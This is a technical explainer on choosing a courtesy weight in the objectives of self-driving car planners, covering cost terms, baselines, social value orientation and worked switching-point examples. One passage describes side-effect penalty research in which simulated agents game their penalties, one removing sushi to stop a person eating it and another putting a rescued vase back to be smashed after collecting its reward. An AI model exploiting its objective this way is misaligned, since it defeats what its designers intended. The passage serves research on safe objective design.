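# Weighing Courtesy Against Self-Interest in an Autonomous System's Objective

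## What a planner's objective is and where courtesy comes in

In motion planning for self-driving cars and other robots, a *courtesy weight* is a number that sets how much inconvenience to other people counts against the machine's own progress. At zero, the inconvenience has no effect on the plan, and larger values make the machine give way more readily. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) built such a weight, written λ, into the planning software of a simulated car. The software cannot work out the right λ from anything it measures on the road, so a person has to supply the value or a method for finding one. Nearly all the evidence on how to choose the weight comes from driving, though a delivery robot on a crowded pavement raises the same problem.

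### Scoring plans

Suppose a car in the right-hand lane has to move into the left one, where another driver is travelling slightly behind it. The car's *planner*, the software that chooses its movements, compares possible sequences of steering and acceleration over a short period ahead, the *horizon*. One plan is to merge at once, ahead of the other driver, and another is to slow down and merge behind. The planner uses an *objective*, or *cost function*, to compute a single number for each plan, and it selects the plan with the lowest number. The car carries out only the first step of that plan before the planner repeats the calculation with the new positions and speeds. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Repeating the calculation allows the planner to correct a wrong prediction about the other driver.

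In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the planner looked one second ahead, in ten equal steps. It searched for the plan that best met its objective by improving the car's actions while holding the human's fixed, and then doing the reverse. Other planners choose from a ready-made list. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe one of these, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won a public driving-software challenge in 2023. It generates 15 candidate plans with different target speeds, looks four seconds ahead, scores each plan for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and executes the best.

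The objective itself is usually a sum of several terms, each of which measures one thing that can go badly. Sun and colleagues used four kinds:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Closeness to surrounding cars: e^(−d) for each car at distance d, added up |
| Speed | The squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit |
| Comfort | Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the rate of steering |
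| Distance to goal | e^(d/w), where d is the distance to the target lane and w the width of a lane |

A *weight* multiplies each term before the planner adds them up:

C = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₙfₙ

The f's are the terms and the θ's are the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging ahead scores 1 for delay and 3 for closeness to other cars, while merging behind scores 4 for delay and 1 for closeness. The car picks the option with the lower weighted total. If both weights are 1, the totals are 4 for merging ahead and 5 for merging behind, so the car merges ahead. If the weight on closeness rises to 2 with the same traffic, the totals become 7 and 6, and the car merges behind.

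The size of a weight means little without the unit of the term it multiplies. When Sun and colleagues fitted weights to recordings of human lane changes, using only the terms in the table, the weight on speed was about 20,800 and the weight on safety was 4.37. The two terms have different scales, and the weights compensate for the difference, so their ratio does not show that the drivers valued speed nearly five thousand times more than safety. Likewise, a λ of 10 may produce quite different driving in two different planners.

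Some researchers write a *reward* that the system maximises instead of a cost that it minimises. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so what holds for the design of one holds for the other. They also list what a full objective for driving might have to include: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on people outside the car. The objective has to combine all of these into one number so that the planner can rank plans.

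The weights in such a sum are *meta-parameters*, numbers that the planner takes as given and that someone must choose from outside. The planner cannot choose them by its usual method of minimising cost, because it would set every weight to zero, making the cost of every plan zero. More computing power does not help, since, as Knox and colleagues write, a perfect optimiser "is only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing."

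### From avoiding people to expecting them to brake

The four terms in the table describe how well the car is doing. The safety term also protects other people, since a crash hurts everyone in it. But the objective is still selfish in a narrow sense. If the other driver has to brake hard to let the car in, her braking adds nothing to the total as long as the two cars keep a tolerable distance.

For years, a selfish objective did little harm because of how planners dealt with people. A typical planner first predicted where each person would go, sometimes just by assuming a constant speed, and then looked for a path that stayed clear. The prediction did not depend on what the car did. In dense traffic, if the planner assumes the driver in the left lane will hold her speed no matter what, a gap slightly too short for the car stays too short, and every plan that enters it looks like a collision.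 *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the resulting cars as never getting to merge on a highway, or getting stuck at four-way stops. Even with a selfish objective, such cars impose on hardly anyone, except perhaps the people queueing behind them.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, set out to cure the timidity. They called the driving of the older planners "defensive and opaque", and observed that a car's actions affect what other drivers do whether or not the planner takes account of it. Their planner does take account of it. Write r for the car's plan and h for the other driver's. The calculation then has two layers:

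1. For any plan r, the planner predicts the driver's response h(r), which is the h that minimises the driver's own cost Cₕ(r, h).
2. The planner then selects the r that minimises the car's cost Cᵣ(r, h(r)), with the driver's response already included.

Sadigh and colleagues obtained the driver's cost function by *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers the weights that would make recorded behaviour look close to optimal. They also made a large simplification by modelling a driver who treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses her best response, without trying to influence the car in turn. Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, explains that they did not solve the full two-sided game because the computation is intractable, the game can have many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person has in mind, and people do not reason like that in everyday tasks.

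On a poster for the work, Sadigh and colleagues compare the lane change under two planners. The planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the one that models her response merges ahead, predicting that she will brake. A later paper, *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), isolates the mechanism in a case where the gap is too small for the car. If the car gradually angles its nose into the lane, the simulated human yields. Of the prediction models compared, only the one that includes her response predicts this.

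In 2016, the car also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these moves; they resulted from the optimisation. In the follow-up paper *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) gave the car a reason to probe, and it inched forward at an intersection to find out whether it could go through.

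Dragan reports that in a user study in a driving simulator, people's reactions to the new planner gave the car a significantly higher reward than their reactions to the old one. This was an improvement by the researchers' measure, but it covers only the car's own reward, so it doesn't show whether the people in the other cars were better or worse off. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the resulting actions more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. This claim has some merit, since the car's objective still penalises collisions, and the car does not merge in front of a driver it senses is distracted. But only the risk of a crash restrains the car, not the trouble it causes an attentive driver, who will brake in time.

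Two years later, Sun and colleagues, again including Dragan, argued that as planners get better at optimising, the objective has to include more of what people want from the car. Cars had begun to cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first, which is sometimes good but not as a constant habit. The researchers added a *courtesy term* to the objective, weighted by λ, that measures how much worse off the car makes another driver than she would otherwise have been.

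### Where the weights sit in current planners

Researchers still use planners of the kind described so far. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) is a recent design based on model predictive control. According to *G2DP* (2026), many leading learned planners also keep a conventional final stage, which uses rules or optimisation to repair a path proposed by a neural network. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) covers a third arrangement, in which a learned module adjusts a classical planner's weights as the surroundings change. This does not remove the choice of meta-parameter where the module learns by maximising a reward, because whoever writes the reward has to make that choice instead.

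*End-to-end* systems depart furthest from the classical pattern, since a single network turns camera images into driving commands. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers first train the network to imitate logged human driving and then refine it, sometimes by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error against a reward). During the imitation stage, developers don't specify a courtesy weight, so the network learns whatever trade-off the recorded drivers were making.

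Xiong and colleagues train their policy by *self-play* instead of on human recordings, in a simulator where copies of the same network drive all the cars. The reward is a weighted sum much like the one above. Reaching the goal has a fixed weight of 1. The weight on collisions varies between 0 and 3, and the weights on comfort and on excessive lane changes vary between 0 and 0.1. Each simulated car draws its own weights at the start of an episode and receives them as an input, so one network learns to drive under many objectives. Their table of coefficients has no entry for the braking or delay that a car causes someone else, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero in Sun and colleagues' terms.

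An input of this kind can be adjusted after training to change how the car drives. Distelzweig and colleagues obtained aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one network by changing ten numbers. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses the same three profiles, plus two in between, to let a car retry a situation in another style. The values still have to be chosen, and Distelzweig and colleagues note that, once the network exists, the design effort shifts to searching over the reward coefficients.

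Some training rewards are not plain sums. In the second training stage of *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), a collision or a departure from the drivable area cancels the whole planning reward, whatever the car gained elsewhere. Leaving a term out of the reward has the same effect as giving it zero weight. For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) traced part of their policies' poor benchmark results to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs.

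The old contrast between timid and pushy planners also appears in these systems. Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM-Closed, which predicts that everyone will hold their speed, against a self-play policy whose reward depended only on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with simple rule-following traffic, the rule-based planner scored 64 out of 100 and the learned one 58. On 1,000 scenes that demanded interaction, they scored 24 and 45. Part of that gap arises because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but the researchers attribute the learned policy's lead to assertive manoeuvring. They also found that the policy caused more collisions when the surrounding traffic did not behave like the copies it had trained with. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that self-play policies that maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and be unable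 to coordinate safely with people.

### A number that is difficult to set

In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues described the balance between the car's own interests and the other driver's as "a meta-parameter that is difficult to set." Their formulation allows the weight λ to take any value from zero upwards, and the mathematics gives no basis for choosing one value over another.

One way to choose λ is to copy human drivers, who already make this trade-off. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate the λ that best fits their driving. Sun and colleagues did this with recordings from a Californian highway, and warned against treating the result as a target. They wrote that the method may yield a good model of human drivers, but "that might not be what we want the car to optimize for." They suggested that designers might set λ above the human level, particularly when the car has no passenger.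 Traffic recordings cannot confirm or refute this suggestion, because it is a judgement about how cars ought to behave.

There is also no agreed test for a value once someone has chosen it. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether an objective serves the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those people, and expect the proper balance between their interests to differ by region. As far as they could tell, the common practice was to train a system, watch it drive, and consider what in the objective might explain any undesirable behavior.

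Anyone who chooses λ, or judges a choice already made, therefore needs to define the courtesy term first, because the same λ produces different driving when "worse off" means something different. They can then work out how a given weight affects the car's behaviour and recognise the signs of a value that is too low or too high. A designer who knows those signs can set a value and check it, or learn one from how people drive or what they say they prefer. Each method relies on somebody's judgement of what counts as good driving, which leaves the question of who should make that judgement for a car on a public road.

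## Defining courtesy: whose cost counts, and compared with what

The meaning of a courtesy weight depends on the term it multiplies. One designer may measure how much worse off the other driver is than if the car had not been on the road, and another may measure how much worse off she is than if the car had kept going as it was. Other researchers make no comparison and count everything that happens to her, whether or not the car caused it.

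### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues built the car's objective from two parts:

C = C_own + λ · C_courtesy

C_own is the selfish sum of safety, speed, comfort and distance to goal. For each plan r, the planner works out the courtesy term in three steps:

1. It predicts the other driver's response, h(r).
2. It calculates her cost over the planning horizon, Cₕ(r, h(r)).
3. It subtracts C_base, the lowest cost she could have achieved in an imagined *baseline* situation, and replaces any negative result with zero.

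In symbols:

C_courtesy = max{0, Cₕ(r, h(r)) − C_base}

The calculation requires the other driver's cost function, which Sun and colleagues assumed the car already has. In their simulations, her cost has the same four kinds of terms as the car's own. "Inconvenience" therefore means that she ends up closer to other cars, further from the speed limit, less comfortable or further from where she wants to be, and annoyance alone doesn't count.

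Because of the cut-off at zero, a plan that leaves the driver better off than in the baseline scores zero, the same as a plan that leaves her no better or worse off. Sun and colleagues justify this by *loss aversion*, the finding that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If the driver judges her situation against the baseline, the car should try harder to avoid making it worse than to make it better. This is a reason to give help less weight than harm, but it doesn't by itself justify giving help no weight.

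The researchers also considered using the driver's whole cost, Cₕ, with no baseline, but rejected this because it would penalise the car for costs it had not caused, which could make it too timid. For example, traffic might keep a driver waiting to pull out of a side road whether or not the car was there, but the car could shorten her wait by stopping. Using her whole cost would penalise the car for every second it could have saved her, and with a large λ it would stop for everybody.

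Subtracting a baseline does not solve this problem on its own. C_base is fixed when the car plans, so subtracting it lowers every plan's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Only the cut-off at zero can change which plan the car chooses, and only if some plan would leave the driver better off than in the baseline. Whether a courteous car behaves differently from one that counts the driver's whole cost therefore depends on which baseline the designer picks.

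### Three baselines

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. In the *car-absent* baseline, the car is not on the road, which they called a very generous standard. In the *helpful-car* baseline, the car does whatever minimises the driver's cost, such as braking to let her in or holding back other traffic. They doubted this was fair, since the car may have a passenger whose needs also matter. In the *carry-on* baseline, the car continues as it was, for instance by holding its speed, and the driver responds as best she can.

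The choice of baseline often makes no difference. In the lane-change and left-turn simulations, the driver would have gone straight on undisturbed under all three baselines. The baselines diverge in a case designed to separate them, where a driver wants to turn right and the car is coming straight on from her left. She would turn at once if the car were absent or fully helpful, but would have to slow down and let it pass if it carried on.

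For example, suppose the car's cost is 1 if it goes first and 4 if it yields, and the driver's cost is 2 if she turns at once and 6 if she has to wait.

| What λ multiplies | Total if the car goes first | Total if the car yields | The car yields when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy term, car-absent or helpful-car baseline (C_base = 2) | 1 + 4λ | 4 | λ is above 0.75 |
| Courtesy term, carry-on baseline (C_base = 6) | 1 | 4 | never |
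| The driver's whole cost | 1 + 6λ | 4 + 2λ | λ is above 0.75 |

The simulated car likewise yielded under the car-absent and helpful-car baselines and went first under the carry-on baseline. In that last case, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so going first added nothing to her cost, while braking would have raised the car's own. Raising λ would not change this result, because the added cost it multiplies is zero.

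The bottom row of the table has the same threshold as the top one, as always happens with the helpful-car baseline. C_base is then the lowest cost that any combination of plans could give the driver, so no plan can beat it and the cut-off never operates. The car-absent baseline usually has the same effect, because in these cost functions the car's presence can only add to the driver's cost unless it gets another vehicle out of her way. The objection that counting her whole cost makes the car too timid therefore applies equally to the helpful-car baseline. Of the three, only the carry-on baseline reliably avoids penalizing the car for trouble that it didn't add to.

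In a second simulation, the helpful-car baseline led the car to obstruct one driver for the sake of another. An obstruction blocks the car's lane on a two-way road, so the car must enter an oncoming driver's lane to get past. A selfish car pulls out and makes her brake, while a courteous one waits for her to pass. Sun and colleagues then put a third vehicle behind the car and applied the courtesy term only to the oncoming driver. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block the third vehicle, kept it there until she had passed, and then finished its own manoeuvre. In the baseline, nobody gets in her way, so any delay the third vehicle caused her would have counted against the car. Under the car-absent baseline, the car would have had no reason to block the third vehicle if that vehicle would have delayed her even without the car there.

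Sun and colleagues describe the blocking as truly collaborative, though they concede that it may not be practical on real roads. They treated the third vehicle as a machine with no one inside. If someone had been inside, the manoeuvre would have been courteous to one person but delayed another, and the objective would not have included that delay.

The carry-on baseline has a different weakness, because the planner recalculates every tenth of a second and resets the baseline to the car's latest action each time. Once the car has begun to accelerate towards a junction, "carrying on" means continuing to accelerate, so the courtesy term no longer counts the resulting inconvenience.

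Researchers in AI safety faced the same problem when designing penalties for *side effects*, the unintended changes a system makes to its surroundings while doing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid-based simulations. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because an eaten dish counted as a change. When the penalty measured difference from a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both faults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) later adopted this stepwise baseline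 and, like the work of Sun and colleagues, penalises only negative effects.

The stepwise baseline resembles the carry-on baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues give an example of how the stepwise baseline fails. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so almost any other action looks harmless by comparison, including spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better default but say that such defaults are hard to define in general. A car's designer has an easier job because keeping to the lane at a steady speed is a sensible default on most roads.

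Philosophical work on harm makes a similar point. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) holds that any question about harm requires a default action for comparison. This default need not be doing nothing, and the paper offers no general method for finding it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses the default to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If tipping is the default, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter. Otherwise, the customer only fails to benefit him. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about which default is right.

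Under the helpful-car baseline, every favour the car withholds counts as a harm. A designer who chooses a baseline is therefore judging what drivers owe each other. Right of way would be one natural guide, though none of the three baselines refers to it. If the car has priority at the junction, the other driver has little reason to complain when it carries on. If she has priority, the car-absent baseline better describes what she is entitled to expect.

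*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) also uses the car-absent baseline, in this case for choosing routes through a city. The paper defines a car's *marginal cost* as the total change in everyone else's travel time compared with a simulation without that car. It multiplies this by a weight β and adds the result to the car's own travel time. It doesn't cut the marginal cost off at zero, so a car whose presence sped up the others would get credit for it.

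The simulation of Ingolstadt had 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them automated. Selfish routing made the human drivers' journeys 1.7% longer than before the automated cars arrived, and setting β to 0.1 reduced this increase to 1.1%. Raising β to 0.2 reduced it by only another 0.1 percentage points, while the average over all vehicles got worse by 0.5 percentage points. Computing the baseline takes many extra simulation runs, because each automated car requires a separate run with that car removed. Training took more than four million of these runs.

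### Shares and angles

Other researchers give the other driver's whole outcome a share of the objective. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, had a car and a human driver swap lanes on a short stretch of road. Their planner maximises

R = α · R_own + (1 − α) · R_other

where α is the *selfishness factor*. At 1, the car ignores the human driver's reward, at 0 it ignores its own, and at 0.5 it counts them equally. The researchers tried six values of α in a user study.

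Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed *social value orientation* from psychology, where it measures how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. They write it as an angle φ:

R = cos φ · r_own + sin φ · r_other

An *egoistic* driver has an angle of about 0°. A *prosocial* driver, who wants the best joint result, has an angle of about 45°, and an *altruistic* driver, who considers only the other person's reward, has one of about 90°. A *competitive* driver, at about −45°, will give up some of their own reward to reduce the other person's. Schwarting and colleagues set the car's own angle and also estimated the angles of human drivers from recorded traffic.

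The formulas are easy to convert, because multiplying a whole objective by a positive number does not change which plan comes out best. Dividing Bansal's formula by α, or Schwarting's by cos φ, leaves the car's own reward with a weight of 1. The weight on the other person's reward is then

λ = (1 − α)/α = tan φ

| Selfishness factor α | Weight λ | Angle φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 14° |
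| 0.6 | 0.67 | 34° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 45° |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 56° |
| 0.2 | 4 | 76° |
| 0 | no finite value | 90° |

Equal steps in α produce unequal steps in λ. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.6 raises λ by about 0.4, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raises λ by 2.5. Someone tuning a planner by moving α in even steps will change λ much more per step at the generous end. A competitive angle corresponds to a negative λ, which Sun and colleagues do not allow.

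α and λ match exactly only when λ multiplies the other person's whole outcome, measured in the same units. A courtesy term still leads to the same choice of plan if no plan can give the other person a lower cost than the baseline, because the term then differs from the whole cost by a constant. The match no longer holds once the cut-off applies. In the right-turn example, a car with an α of 0.5 yields, because that is equivalent to a λ of 1 on the driver's whole cost. If the courtesy term uses the carry-on baseline instead, no value of λ makes the car yield.

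The planners also predict the other driver's actions differently, so a converted weight may not reproduce the original driving. Sun and colleagues' planner predicts that she will do what is best for herself. Bansal and colleagues' planner picks both drivers' actions to maximise the joint reward, so changing α also changes its prediction of her actions. At an α of 1, it predicts that she will help the car reach its goal, which drivers seldom do. Schwarting and colleagues give each driver a separate angle and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own.

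Even the angle formula does not always weigh the same quantities. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of traffic at bottlenecks, sin φ multiplies the extra delay that one more vehicle adds to the whole system. That delay is closer to the car-absent courtesy term than to another driver's whole outcome, so an angle of 45° does not express the same preference in this model as in Schwarting's.

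### What a driver can know about the others

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose *SocialDriveGen* system generates traffic scenes for testing self-driving software, make two criticisms of the single angle. One is that it does not distinguish recklessness from selfishness. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and little about anyone else's, whereas a reckless driver cares little about either. The angle fixes only the ratio between the two concerns, so it cannot show that both are weak.

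Their other criticism is that earlier models let a driver care about everything the other person wants, including goals that nobody outside her car can see. Another driver may be trying to reach the next exit, but her neighbours usually can't tell. In their view, a driver can realistically care only about what can be inferred about other people, such as their safety and comfort. They therefore separate the *intrinsic* reward, which covers safety, comfort and ordinary rules of driving, from the *extrinsic* reward for completing a particular task:

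R = k · (cos φ · intrinsic_own + sin φ · intrinsic_other) + extrinsic_own

The multiplier k sets how much safety and comfort, both the driver's own and other people's, count relative to getting the task done. Tian and colleagues call it λ, but this report uses k because the multiplier is not a courtesy weight. A low k describes a reckless driver, and a high k with an angle near zero describes a selfish one.

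Lowering k from 1 to 0.3 raised the average task reward from 0.37 to 0.69, which suggests that k controls how single-mindedly a simulated driver pursues a goal. The evidence for the angle φ is weaker. Changing it from 0° to 45° reduced the share of scenes with a close encounter from 67.3% to 63.6%, and changing it to −45° raised the share to 72.7%. All the reported percentages are whole multiples of 1/55, so these differences may amount to only two or three scenes. The experiment also tests only whether the two settings can steer a simulation, not whether real drivers care about each other in this way.

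The criticism about recklessness applies to the angle considered by itself. Schwarting and colleagues' r_own is a weighted sum, so a designer could describe a reckless driver by lowering its safety weight. The point about hidden goals is harder to answer. Sun and colleagues' model of the driver includes a term for distance to her target lane, and Bansal and colleagues assume that the car has information about which lane she wants. A turn signal often, but not always, provides this information. But if such goals are left out, a car that makes someone miss her exit without making her brake would count as perfectly courteous.

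A manoeuvre can also look safer from one car than from another. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead of her, its sensors may show a comfortable gap even though the move frightens her. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, therefore calculated the risk of each collision twice, once from the car's side and once from the other road user's, allowing for how well that person could predict the car. In one merging scene, the car took a narrow gap when the other road users could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged further back when they were less certain.

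Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios with the planner minimising the car's own risk, the others' risk, or the average of the two, which amounts to an α of 0.5 applied to risk. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average reduced the risk to each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3% and raised the car's own by between 7.5% and 8.7%. Minimising only the others' risk gave the highest total risk because the car exposed itself to so much danger. These figures depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers set by hand, since models of how other people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car.

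### Courtesy to several people at once

Sun and colleagues studied courtesy to one driver and identified courtesy to many as an open problem. The obvious extension is to add everyone's costs together, as the traffic prediction method *SocialTraj* (2025) does by defining the "other" in the angle formula as all the surrounding vehicles combined. With a sum, the same angle makes the car more deferential in heavy traffic because more people's costs are included. An average keeps the balance steady as traffic grows, but each person then counts for less.

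A total or an average can also hide one person who fares very badly. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the alternatives with an agent that plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for several others, who start from different places. When the agent maximised the others' average reward, it left the doll near most of them. When it considered only the worst-off, it put the doll where the longest walk any of them faced was as short as possible. When it was penalised for making anyone worse off and got no credit for improvements, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have inconvenienced one of the others. The agent gave the others a weight of 10 in all three cases.

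A designer can also give each person a separate weight, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call a *caring coefficient*. In another of their examples, the shortest route to an exit runs through somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through it. The agent takes the short cut if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around if it is 1. If the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps the next person out as well, because the owner's 20 points count as 200. The next person then has to take the long way round. The agent gives that person the same weight as itself in all three cases, but the owner's heavily weighted loss outweighs the inconvenience of the longer route.

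Separate weights also have to correct for differences in scale. If one person's reward runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, adding them gives the second person far more influence. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the caring coefficients might correct for this, but admit that the right values may be hard to find. Planners for cars usually avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has much the same cost function, which hides differences between, say, a lorry driver and a cyclist.

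Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several of these rules in one planner. It deals with the risk of injury rather than inconvenience, but the choices are the same. The planner gives each road user a risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk part of the objective is then

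J = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

J_B is the average risk, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. J_R discounts risk to people who are responsible for creating it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100%, so the planner doesn't ignore anyone completely. The planner also has a limit on acceptable risk, separate from this sum, and may choose a plan that exceeds the limit only if it has no alternative.

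In 2,000 simulated scenarios, this planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to less risk than a selfish planner did, while the risk to the car itself was similar. The test left out the discount for responsibility because the simulated traffic could not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues report a further objection from critics that the principles can directly oppose each other. For example, risks of 1 and 5 have a lower average than risks of 4 and 4 but are much less equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also adds a preference for fairness to social value orientation, and any such addition requires setting another weight. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weight in the simulations and left the real values to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users."

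## What a weight does, and when a limit does better

A courtesy weight sets how much worse a plan can be for the car for each unit of inconvenience it spares another person. Whether the weight changes the car's behaviour depends on the plans available. In the lane-change example, the planner might compare three plans, shown in the table with invented figures. "Inconvenience" is the courtesy term, measured against a baseline in which the other driver carries on undisturbed.

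| Plan | Car's own cost | Inconvenience to the driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 2 | 6 | 2 + 6λ |
| Merge ahead with a wide gap | 4 | 2 | 4 + 2λ |
| Wait and merge behind | 9 | 0 | 9 |

### Where behaviour switches

When λ is 0, the car cuts in, because 2 is the lowest total. Raising λ adds to the total for cutting in three times as fast as to the total for the wide gap. The two are equal when

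2 + 6λ = 4 + 2λ, which gives λ = 0.5

and the wide gap and waiting are equal when

4 + 2λ = 9, which gives λ = 2.5

The car cuts in if λ is below 0.5, takes the wide gap if λ is between 0.5 and 2.5, and waits if λ is above 2.5. Each switching point is the increase in the car's cost divided by the reduction in the driver's inconvenience. Taking the wide gap instead of cutting in adds 2 to the car's cost and reduces her inconvenience by 4, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Waiting instead of taking the wide gap adds another 5 to the car's cost and reduces her inconvenience by only 2 more, which gives 5/2 = 2.5.

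Changing λ between the switching points has no effect. Values of 0.6 and 2.4 produce the same merge, but going from 2.4 to 2.6 more than doubles the car's own cost. If λ is set to each whole number from 0 to 10, the car cuts in once, takes the wide gap twice and waits eight times. Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that a weight corresponds to a slope on the curve of possible trade-offs, so evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced outcomes.

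A real planner can usually vary a plan continuously, so raising the weight changes the plan gradually within one kind of manoeuvre, but the switch from one kind to another is still abrupt. Sun and colleagues ran a lane change at one-tenth scale with both cars starting at 0.85 metres per second. As λ rose, the car left a wider gap when it merged ahead and the human driver braked less, until she could hold her speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her instead.

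The switching points also depend on units. If an engineer rewrites the car's own cost in units a tenth of the size, the three plans cost 20, 40 and 90. The driving situation hasn't changed, but the switching points are now 5 and 25, and a λ of 3, which used to make the car wait, now makes it cut in. Anyone who rescales a term therefore has to rescale λ as well. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare terms in different units. They suggest expressing everything in money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This would put the terms in the same units, but someone would still have to decide how much money to assign to making a stranger brake.

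Traffic can change what the car does even if nobody touches λ. Suppose the road fills up and the car can no longer leave a wide gap. It must now cut in close or wait, and the choice switches at a λ of 7/6, or about 1.17. A car with a λ of 1 cuts in close, while a car with a λ of 2 waits. Tests in light traffic would not have revealed this difference, because both cars left the same wide gap there. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on the situation among the main drawbacks of weights, along with how easily people misread them.

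### Counting one harm twice

The terms of an objective can overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, so a dent in the car counts twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair term already covers it.

A courtesy term is especially likely to overlap with other terms in the objective. In Sun and colleagues' planner, a near miss enters the total twice, first through the car's safety term and again, multiplied by λ, through the courtesy term, because the other driver's cost also covers safety. This is reasonable if each term represents the danger to the people in one vehicle, but it is double counting if the designer has already raised the car's safety weight to protect everyone on the road.

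In the merge, suppose that 1 of the car's 2 points for cutting in represents danger to the other driver, which her 6 points already include. Removing the duplicate lowers the car's own cost of cutting in to 1 and moves the first switching point from 0.5 to 0.75. A λ of 0.6 would produce the wide gap before the correction and a close cut after it. Correcting the objective can therefore make the car less courteous unless someone also resets λ.

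### Good plans that no weight selects

In a fourth plan, the car holds back for a few seconds and merges ahead of the driver once a larger gap has opened. The car's own cost is 6.5 and the driver's inconvenience is 1.2. This plan is *efficient* (or Pareto-efficient), meaning that no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. The wide-gap plan has a lower cost for the car but inconveniences the driver more, and waiting does the reverse.

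To choose this late merge, the planner has to rate it above both of those plans:

- It beats the wide gap when 6.5 + 1.2λ is less than 4 + 2λ, so λ must be above 3.125.
- It beats waiting when 6.5 + 1.2λ is less than 9, so λ must be below about 2.08.

No λ meets both conditions. The wide gap and waiting have an average own cost of 6.5 and an average inconvenience of 1, which is slightly better than the late merge. For any λ, at least one of these two plans has a total no higher than their average, so that plan beats the late merge.

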